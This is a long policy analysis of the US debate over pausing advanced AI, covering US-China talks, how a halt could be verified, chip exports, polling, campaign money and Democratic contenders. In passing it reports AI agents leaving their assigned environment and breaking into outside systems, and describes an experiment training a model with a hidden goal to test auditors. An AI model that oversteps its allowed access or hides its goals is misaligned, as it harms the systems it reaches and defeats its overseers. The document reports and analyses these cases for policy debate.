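Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not begun. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Like the Kill Switch Act, the channel would work only if someone noticed the incident.

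Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19 and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) added that China's record of the meeting was short and gave few details. The two governments have agreed to discuss safety and perhaps to adopt some common rules, but neither has offered to stop any AI development.

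Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger of AI in stronger terms. That same week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

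The essay's implications for policy are harder to judge. It does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are talking openly about AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, published in September, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people worried about AI needed to make China "properly scared" too (Smith, 2026). The *Qiushi* essay suggests that some people in Beijing are already scared, but the companies don't seem to be.

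### Checking that a halt is real

If American companies stopped and Chinese companies only pretended to, the United States would be worse off than if nobody had stopped. An agreement would therefore need a way for each country to check on the other. Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, which inspectors could look for.

Governments could begin by counting chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and manufacturers could give each chip a serial number and a way to report its location. Inspectors would compare the number of chips a country had bought with the number they found in its data centers. Large data centers are hard to hide because a site with 100,000 advanced chips needs about 140 megawatts of power, and satellites can photograph its substations and cooling equipment.

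Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Companies could report every training run above a threshold, and inspectors could check those reports against the machines' records. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit of Harvard proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the training to check the company's report.

The first problem could be an inaccurate chip count. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Inspectors who counted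 only the chips inside China would miss those. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which do not appear in any American company's sales records.

A small site is much harder to find than a large one. A thousand advanced chips need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building might use. At 40 percent efficiency, they would reach the Sanders–Casar threshold in a little under ten months. Better training methods would let a hidden site do more.

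Reports of training runs have another weakness, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, which can look like ordinary use from the outside. A company could pass off training as ordinary use unless inspectors had access to its software as well as its buildings.

Arms control offers both good and bad precedents for verifying a pause. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's factories and checked what left them. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program after signing it. The biggest training runs need large facilities, as missile production does, but small, efficient runs may become as hard to detect as work on biological weapons.

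RAND, a research organization that advises the U.S. government, has recommended that the government start building technology to verify possible agreements and learn more about who has computing power at home and abroad, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. If the tools still need building, the United States and China could not yet sign a reliable halt. But inspectors would only have to make it hard for a cheater to gain an important lead before someone noticed, which would not require finding every hidden chip.

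### Chip exports and the Nvidia affair

Controls on chip exports appeal both to Democrats who want to stay ahead of China and to those who want a pause. Fewer chips in China mean a longer American lead, which would also let American companies pause for longer before China catches up. Sanders's data center bill includes an export ban covering every country without comparable laws.

Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Senate Banking Committee in January, has combined the two positions more clearly than anyone else. At Huang's hearing, she called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", which could mean a pause or only audits, and promised to fight for that in the new Congress. She then said that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had not met one American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript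 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026) described three chip measures that Congress was negotiating in late November as part of the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to review, and perhaps block, licenses to export advanced chips to countries such as China. The MATCH Act would try to align allies' rules on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure, would require ways to verify where controlled chips are. Inspectors checking compliance with a halt would need much the same technology.

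Serious talks with China may end support for export controls. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agreed, by Patel's account, that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it thought a global treaty would be necessary. The controls antagonize China and encourage it to make more of its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count. Democrats who wanted a joint halt might trade some of the controls for inspections, but those who wanted to win the race would keep them.

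The Nvidia affair put chip exports at the center of Democrats' plans for January. Huang had acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. U.S. officials reportedly suspected her of having ties to Chinese intelligence, though Beijing denied the spying allegations. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12. On November 23, after Trump intervened, it said its board had reinstated him and was satisfied that his return posed no risk to national security. Huang says Nvidia has followed the export rules.

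The sales matter more for AI policy than the relationship does. Mascaro and Jalonick (2026) reported in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* that Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said Nvidia had reportedly received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies tied to the Chinese military. Beeton added that the Trump administration had demanded a share of the proceeds. If 200,000 of those chips could each perform up to a thousand trillion operations a second and ran at 40 percent efficiency, together they would reach the Sanders–Casar threshold in about a day and a half.

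Democrats can now accuse Trump of arming the rival he says he is beating. Ron Wyden said "our national security is for sale", and Robert Garcia of California, who will chair the House oversight committee, promised an investigation. Some Republicans were also angry. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska said the country could not claim to want to win the AI competition and then give China its best technology.

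None of this makes it safer for the United States to stop alone. Every chip that reaches China shortens the time American companies could pause without losing their lead. The affair has damaged the administration's credibility on China, but it has also strengthened the objection that China would catch up during a pause.

### "Pause to do what?"

Rahm Emanuel raised the second objection in August. He was the only potential presidential candidate who offered Axios something of a critique of Sanders's call for a pause. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. He was thinking mostly about electricity, and went on to say that the country needed a plan for its energy needs, with faster permits and a requirement that the biggest technology companies pay for grid upgrades. That was a sensible answer to the data center moratorium, but it had little to do with whether anyone could control advanced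 AI.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, also asked, on safety grounds, what a pause would be for. On September 3, Sanders quoted Patel's description of the OpenAI agents in a post on X demanding an immediate pause. Patel replied that pausing right away "would increase the risk of AI takeover", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He wanted supporters to answer the question "Pause to do what?", though he thought a pause might become important later.

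Patel would support a pause just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. Developers could use the time to make sure that the models about to start that process were closely monitored, had the right goals and could pass those goals on to their successors. On this view, pausing too early would leave researchers studying models too weak to help with the problem, and might use up the public's patience before the most dangerous moment.

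He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep growing during one. Researchers call the resulting danger an overhang. Suppose that each year the number of AI chips doubled and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. After two years, companies would have four times as many chips, and each chip could do nine times as much. The first model after the pause could therefore have 36 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Without a pause, companies would make that increase in several smaller steps, and testers would have a chance to find problems at each one.

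The overhang would probably be smaller than this. If Congress stopped the next generation of models, investors would cancel some data centers, and researchers would find fewer new methods because they could not test them at full scale. Sanders's March bill would also prevent much of the buildup by stopping data center construction. The two bills together would answer Patel's point about computing power better than the September bill alone.

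Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the U.S. AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would arrive within a year.

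This makes competition with China a reason to pause for security. A company's lead means little if its security is poor, because a competitor can steal its model and get the results without the expense. Outsiders could also test whether such a pause had met its goal, for example by asking government hackers to try to steal a model.

### Whether a regulator would make models safer

Sanders and Casar can reply to Emanuel and Patel that their bill does give the pause a purpose. The pause would last until the AI department had staff and rules, and companies could then resume under its supervision.

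Better supervision would itself reduce some of AI's dangers. Detecting what OpenAI's agents were doing in July did not require a scientific breakthrough. A regulator could have required the company to monitor its agents continuously and stop them when they left their assigned environment. It could also require better security, which would serve Christiano's purpose if the department made it a condition of a charter.

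The end condition is based on the government's readiness rather than scientific progress, but a regulator cannot require a safety method that nobody has invented. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from a solution, even with AI's help. If they are right, the department could open on schedule with excellent staff and careful rules and still be unable to tell whether a much more capable model was safe.

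The sponsors could answer that the pause does not have to solve that problem, because their permanent ban would keep companies from building superintelligence. This is a reasonable defense of the whole bill, but it depends on the department recognizing a forbidden system before a company finishes building it, and researchers are still developing the tests for that.

Congress could also keep the pause in place until independent teams could reliably pass tests such as finding hidden goals in the most capable models available. In one such test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. Teams might never pass such tests reliably, which would make a temporary pause permanent.

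### Findings that would change the argument

A trial inspection could do a lot to settle the dispute over China. Each government could hide a cluster of chips for the test and let the other's inspectors search for it. If the inspectors usually found it, opponents of a pause would have less reason to fear cheating. Evidence of how well Chinese companies do without American models to copy would also help. If a company using mostly Chinese chips took a clear lead in some important ability, or if Beijing refused every form of inspection, supporters of a unilateral pause would have to reconsider. Lifland has already said he would resume development if China was determined to race.

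Whether Patel's objection holds depends on how safety research makes progress. If researchers could learn to detect and correct hidden goals by studying existing models, a pause would give them more time to do so, which would answer his objection. If their methods improved only when a new generation of models arrived, or worked on one generation and failed on the next, a halt today would gain much less. But those failures would also be a reason not to build the next generation at all, so Sanders and Patel could both cite the same result in support of their positions.

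## Voters, campaign money and the 2028 contenders

Democrats who find the case for a pause convincing still have to decide whether supporting one would lose them votes. Most voters in both parties tell pollsters they would accept a pause, but most would prefer strict rules that let development continue. The Democrats considering a run for president have taken much the same position.

### Polls on a pause

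The poll that most closely matches the Sanders–Casar bill came out on September 9, six days after the sponsors announced their plan. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans. Coxon had resigned only the day before the poll came out, so alarm over his post can't explain much of the result.

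A nine-point gap between the parties is small for American politics, but it would probably widen in a campaign because Republican candidates would tell voters whose bill it was.

Support was about as high a year earlier, before AI agents began breaking into outside systems. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted between July 30 and August 4, 2025. The firm told respondents that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation was stronger, and asked whether they supported or opposed it. Sixty-seven percent supported it, 16 percent opposed it, and 17 percent were unsure. The 2026 question added a permanent ban, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, support showed no visible rise after a year of alarming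 news, and opposition was nine points higher. Some people who were unsure in 2025 may have decided against a pause.

Voters sound even more cautious when asked about superintelligence rather than a law. A few days before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building it. The AI Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Eighty-two percent, including 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans, agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

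It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act could agree with this one as readily as supporters of Sanders. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, is closer to overall public opinion: Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

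### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's June survey is the best evidence on how wording affects support, because it made voters choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which amounts to a pause. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, support for the ban was about two-thirds lower, and it lost by 66 percent to 21.

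In both parties, between 64 and 69 percent preferred standards to the ban. The AI Policy Institute concluded that people who supported the ban mostly did not want AI left unregulated. That seems right for June, when the interviews took place, but OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, and more people might prefer the ban now. The Data for Progress poll cannot settle this, because its respondents could support a pause without giving up a milder option.

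The political value of supporting a pause therefore depends on the opponent. A Democrat who wanted a pause could have the more popular position in a general election against a Republican who shares Trump's hands-off policy, but would have the less popular one in a Democratic primary, where most rivals would offer mandatory standards. In a presidential primary with ten candidates, however, a fifth of the vote can be enough to lead. A position that only a fifth of voters prefer might therefore still help a candidate if no rival took it, though few people choose a president on AI policy alone.

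### China and jobs in the question

Most voters want AI developed carefully, even when a poll presents faster development as a way to stay ahead of China. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage the risks, and only 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

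Voters are less united on caution when it could mean falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarized a Politico poll from September in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead. A candidate who supported a pause would have to defend the risk of falling behind, since opponents would surely bring up China in their advertisements.

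Democratic voters are probably less moved by this argument than Republicans. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. The Democrats' preference fits a negotiated pause better than the unilateral one that the Sanders–Casar bill would start with.

Many voters also think the United States has already lost its lead. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults in late June, only 9 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, thought the United States was ahead of China in AI. In both groups, more people thought China was ahead. They are wrong if Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month American lead is close, but it is hard to predict how this belief affects their views on a pause. Someone who thinks the country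 is behind might conclude that a pause would sacrifice little, or that it would let China get further ahead.

Jobs are a safer subject for Democrats. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story on a late September poll, reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters he worried most about jobs like his being lost to "self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate.

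Democrats and Republicans differ more in their fear of losing work than in their wish to protect workers. A February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 50 percent of employed Democrats were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans. Democrats could present a pause as a way to protect those jobs, but it would do little for a voter whose employer is already using AI to cut staff.

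### Worry and priority

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on nearly every measure. In the September poll behind the AP story, 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding that view (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The gap is slightly wider for intense worry. In a poll from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

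Voters can worry about AI and still be hopeful about it. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found that 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 2 percent thought it was moving too slowly. Yet 44 percent were optimistic about its future, compared with 41 percent who were pessimistic. Among Black respondents, a group Democrats depend on, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 14 percentage points.

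People answering these questions don't have to rank AI against other problems, so they can call human control of AI extremely important and say the same about jobs, the economy and the environment. When Gallup asks people to name the country's single most important problem in their own words, the answers are different, and through 2025 very few people named AI or technology. The events of 2026 have presumably raised that number. Beeton wrote after the midterms that AI regulation and data centers had mattered more in them than most people had expected two and a half months earlier. But voters who strongly prefer a pause may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

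Even in the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters saw AI as an issue for later, with 74 percent expecting it to become more important politically than it was in June. Only 41 percent of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. Older people vote at higher rates, especially in midterms and primaries, so people worried about AI make up a larger share of those who vote than of all adults.

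Neither party has gained much from the public's concern about AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarized a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters wanted new AI regulations. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But Labow found that only 23 percent trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI than Republicans, while 21 percent trusted Republicans more, a difference well within the poll's margin of error. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party.

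### The votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in many towns and counties voted on measures to restrict data centers, and nearly all passed. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Giella (2026), in the Newsweek article *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that 46 of 47 passed.

The two counts include different numbers of measures but show nearly the same results. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. If so, opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 measures on CNBC's list, or 98 percent, the same share as in Newsweek's count. The counts probably differ by six measures because the outlets used different definitions. Both would include an outright ban, but one might also include an advisory question or a vote on rezoning a single site.

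Sanders told the Senate in early December that the results were "an unmistakable message". The message was clear about data centers, but the results are weak evidence of support for a pause on AI development, mainly because people oppose data centers for other reasons. Opponents in November complained about electric bills, water use and air pollution. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* described a June survey in which 18 percent of people named water use as a major concern about data centers and another 18 percent named energy use. Only 14 percent said their top concern was a negative view of AI itself.

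The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable over the same months. If hostility to AI were driving the opposition, those views should have become more negative too.

Many opponents would accept a data center on better terms. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent of voters chose to keep data centers out of their area when the alternative was a center with no AI-specific rules. That share fell to 38 percent when the alternative came with safety requirements and worker protections such as retraining, and 47 percent then preferred to let the center be built. Because voters were offered so many measures together, nobody can tell how much of the 19-point drop came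 from the worker protections.

Voters also give up less by blocking a local data center than they would under a national pause. Their town misses out on some tax revenue and construction work, but the company can build a few counties away, and residents can still use AI models that run elsewhere. Under a pause, everyone would give up whatever the next models could do. The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where a company wants to build and residents have already organized against it.

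Still, the measures showed politicians that voters will side against the AI industry in conservative places as well as liberal ones, so trying something bolder is less frightening.

### AI money in the primaries

Most of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one set of national AI rules and opposes stricter state laws. Brockman, a major funder of this campaign against state regulation, also co-wrote with Altman the November proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

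On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Two former congressmen founded it, the Democrat Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had announced. Meta planned to spend $65 million of its own on state elections.

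Neither network campaigns for a pause. Anthropic is the best-known donor on the safety side, and its chief executive calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A Democrat who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill could expect attacks from Leading the Future and little help from Public First, whose largest known donor would have to stop developing new models if the bill passed.

The early primaries gave mixed results. In Illinois in March, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent heavily on two former members of the House, Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina the same month, an affiliate of Public First spent more than $1 million to support Valerie Foushee, one of the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission. She narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. The money could have made the difference, but so could many other factors.

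Alex Bores's campaign in New York's 12th district attracted the most attention, because Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025. Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a state assemblyman, was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the retiring Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat. In its advertisements, the group said little about AI safety and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the federal immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, helped found Palantir.

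A race like this can show whether AI companies' money can make a candidate's campaign harder, but not what voters think of AI regulation, because the advertisements were about other issues. The field was also crowded, with rivals including Micah Lasher, a former Nadler aide, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. A defeat for Bores could be due to their strengths as easily as to the attacks, and the publicity and donations that the attacks brought him could contribute to a victory.

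Scott Wiener's campaign for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco was an even poorer test of AI policy. His best-known rivals both challenged him from the left. They were Saikat Chakrabarti, a software engineer who was once Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, and the city supervisor Connie Chan. Neither was an obvious alternative for voters who wanted looser AI rules than Wiener did.

Super PACs also choose their races, often backing candidates who are likely to win anyway, so counting their victories exaggerates their influence. Their largest effect may be on politicians they never attack. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future attack Bores might decide not to introduce a bill, and that effect would not show up in election results. Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic strategists and pollsters in September for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*. They attributed the party establishment's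 reluctance to confront the industry to big money, timid leaders, short-term campaign incentives and an outdated approach to the economy, among other reasons.

### What the presidential contenders have said

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats seen as possible presidential candidates about Sanders's demand that AI executives "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Only one answered directly, and none embraced the demand. About half did not reply, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg.

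Almost nobody criticized Sanders either. Emanuel came closest when he asked what would come after a pause. Sanders's wording made it awkward to answer either way, because a yes would have sounded like support for halting AI and a no like support for machines that nobody can control.

Several contenders' offices talked about data centers instead. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said she was leading the moratorium bill in the House and declined to comment on halting the technology. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them". Aides to Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey cited a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. All of these answers concern who should bear the burden of data centers, which is a much easier question for a Democrat than whether AI research should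 stop.

The summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation drew clearer statements, and Van Hollen's came closest to calling for a pause. In September he said the country needed to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Taken literally, this is the central idea of the Sanders–Casar bill. But he does not appear to have endorsed the bill, and he may only have meant that Congress should hurry.

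Khanna has the most detailed position, which includes a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. In August he had avoided the question about a halt by saying that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that its development should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical on the subject. He told Axios that he supported a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced the projects on communities. Those three states are among the most important in a presidential election. He has also introduced a resolution on data centers, which Cohen described as a competing vision to Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill.

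Ocasio-Cortez is to Khanna's left on data centers but has said less than he has about regulating frontier models. Her best-known recent remark on AI came after Trump said that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" would resist data centers. She jokingly suggested putting one in Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club.

Murphy criticizes the companies more harshly than the technology. In the essay his office sent to Axios, he called talk of ethical AI "just whitewash". Yet he wants regulation that "allows the research to continue", which rules out a general pause about as plainly as any contender has. Buttigieg's models for regulating AI are the rules for nuclear power and aviation, which do not require a halt either. Kelly was among the officials who responded to Coxon by calling for legislation.

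The governors have mostly combined action in their own states with demands on Washington. When Newsom signed California's new audit rules, he wrote on X that the Trump administration "needs to get off the sidelines". Pritzker published his own agenda and said it was time to "sound the alarm — louder". Shapiro has focused on data centers rather than on what AI models can do.

Nearly all of these contenders now agree that AI is dangerous enough to need federal rules. They differ over who should approve a model and what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. In August, Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that presidential hopefuls might be waiting for the midterms before committing. A month after the election, none of them appears to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

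### Too cautious or too hostile

All five strategists in Winsor's article thought Democrats should be more aggressive toward the AI industry. Carlson said, "Democrats are blowing this." Alex Jacquez, a former Sanders adviser, called trust on AI "a true jump ball" between the parties. In a Navigator Research poll of battleground areas, 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, social media and AI. In the same poll, 65 percent of voters agreed that AI executives belonged to a corrupt elite that profits from harmful products and uses the money to manipulate politics.

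These strategists are not neutral. Alyssa Cass advised Bores, and Ryan O'Donnell runs Data for Progress, which produced the poll showing 68 percent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal. Their advice is mostly about tone and whom to attack. They want Democrats to go after AI executives over children's safety, electric bills and lost jobs, which a candidate could do without mentioning a pause. The poll questions they rely on measure anger at the industry, and a party could respond to that anger with antitrust suits, liability laws or taxes instead of a pause.

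Carlson worries that Republicans will back a data center moratorium before most Democrats do. In August he asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major presidential candidate, apart from Ocasio-Cortez, to support one. He told Axios that Democrats who followed would look slow. This scenario is plausible. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause on them. Hawley has attacked the AI companies for years.

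Other Democrats fear that the party will look hostile to progress. Third Way and the New Democrat Coalition have both made this complaint, though the coalition has toned it down since 2025. Some polling supports their concern. Slightly more people in the Blue Rose survey were optimistic about AI than pessimistic, and the CBS News pollsters found that Americans were hopeful about AI's scientific advances even as they worried about jobs. A candidate who wanted to stop the technology would have to justify the delay to cancer patients, who might benefit from the next model. In his December speech, Sanders acknowledged that people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress", and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", Giella reported.

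That answer is less risky for Sanders than for the contenders. He is 85, represents a safe state and is not planning to run for president again. A Democrat with a real chance of becoming president has to consider that voters who support a pause in a poll might change their minds after months of advertisements about China and delayed cures. Mandatory standards carry little risk for that candidate, because they were more popular than both no regulation and a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey, and they leave room to support a pause later.

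The history of the data center moratorium suggests that this calculation could change quickly. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back one, in late 2025, and most Democrats whom reporters asked at the time rejected the idea. Within a year, candidates in both parties were proposing state moratoriums, including Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, who wanted a conditional one. New York had also passed a one-year halt on the largest data centers. But people living near planned sites had pushed for those measures, in town meetings and then at the polls. AI development has no equivalent group of neighbors who could organize for a pause, so pressure for one would more likely come from another incident like those of the summer.

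William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for the House seat in Michigan's 7th district in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centers. After Coxon's resignation, he called for a pause on both data centers and the development of AI models, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of a disaster such as the release of a bioweapon was too great. His win showed that opposing data centers could help a Democrat win a nomination, but because it came before he called for the pause, it did not test whether voters would support a pause on AI development.

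## Why a pause has not become the party's position

Most voters tell pollsters they would accept a pause, but public acceptance alone doesn't lead parties to adopt a policy. Political scientists who study American parties pay more attention to organized groups and what each wants badly enough to fight for.

### How a demand becomes party policy

Kathleen Bawn and five colleagues gave the best-known version of this account in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012). They describe a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists with intense demands. A union might want easier organizing, while an environmental group might want less coal burned. No group is big enough to win alone, so they agree on a program all of them can accept and work together to nominate candidates who will carry it out. Most voters know little about policy details, so the groups can ask for more than the average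 voter wants, as long as they don't go so far that voters notice.

If this is right, some group in the coalition has to make a demand its top priority and commit money and volunteers to it. The other groups have to tolerate the demand, usually because it does them little harm and they expect the same favor in return. The demand is secure once candidates believe they can't win a nomination without supporting it.

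Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argue in *Asymmetric Politics* (2016) that conservative ideology holds Republicans together, while Democrats are a coalition of social groups, each with its own problems. Democratic politicians therefore tend to offer a specific program for each group. The party's plans for January look much like this. The Reuters story that Claims Journal carried on November 6 described one set of measures for households with high electric bills, another on who pays when AI causes harm, and a third on testing. A pause is awkward for such a party because any protection it gave would go to everyone, so no group would have a special reason to claim it.

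In *On the Theory of Parties* (2018), Nolan McCarty and Eric Schickler argue that the group-centered account gives too little weight to elected politicians, who have power and ambitions of their own. Donald Trump, for example, won the 2016 Republican nomination against the wishes of much of the party's establishment. The pause was also proposed by a politician, Sanders, before any large Democratic group had asked for it.

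Sanders has moved the party from this position before. When he introduced a bill for government health insurance for everyone in 2013, no other senator cosponsored it. After he ran for president in 2016, about a third of Senate Democrats cosponsored his 2017 version, including several who were about to run themselves. This case fits both theories, because National Nurses United had also campaigned for the policy for years. But the policy never became the party's position, and in 2020 Democrats nominated Joe Biden, who opposed it.

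### Five proposals and five wings

The table gives the position of each wing's best-known figures and organizations. Wings don't hold votes, so every entry is a judgment. "No position" means few people in the wing have taken a side in public, or its main organizations have not.

| Proposal | Pro-pause progressives | Abundance Democrats | Labor | Anti-monopoly progressives | Safety-focused legislators |
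|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on advanced AI | Support | Opposition | No position | No position | No position |
| Data center moratorium | Support | Opposition | Division | No position | No position |
| Audits with emergency powers | Support, but want more | Support for testing; less clear on powers | No position | Division | Support |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Support | No position | No position; AFL-CIO president skeptical | Division | No position |
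| Preemption of state AI laws | Opposition | Support | Opposition | Opposition | Division |

The support for a pause in the first column means little, because that wing is made up of the progressives who want one. Of the other four wings, one opposes a pause and three have not taken a side, so the main obstacle is a lack of support rather than open opposition. But some groups may oppose a pause and have had no need to say so yet. The building trades, for instance, would presumably object publicly if a pause came close to passing.

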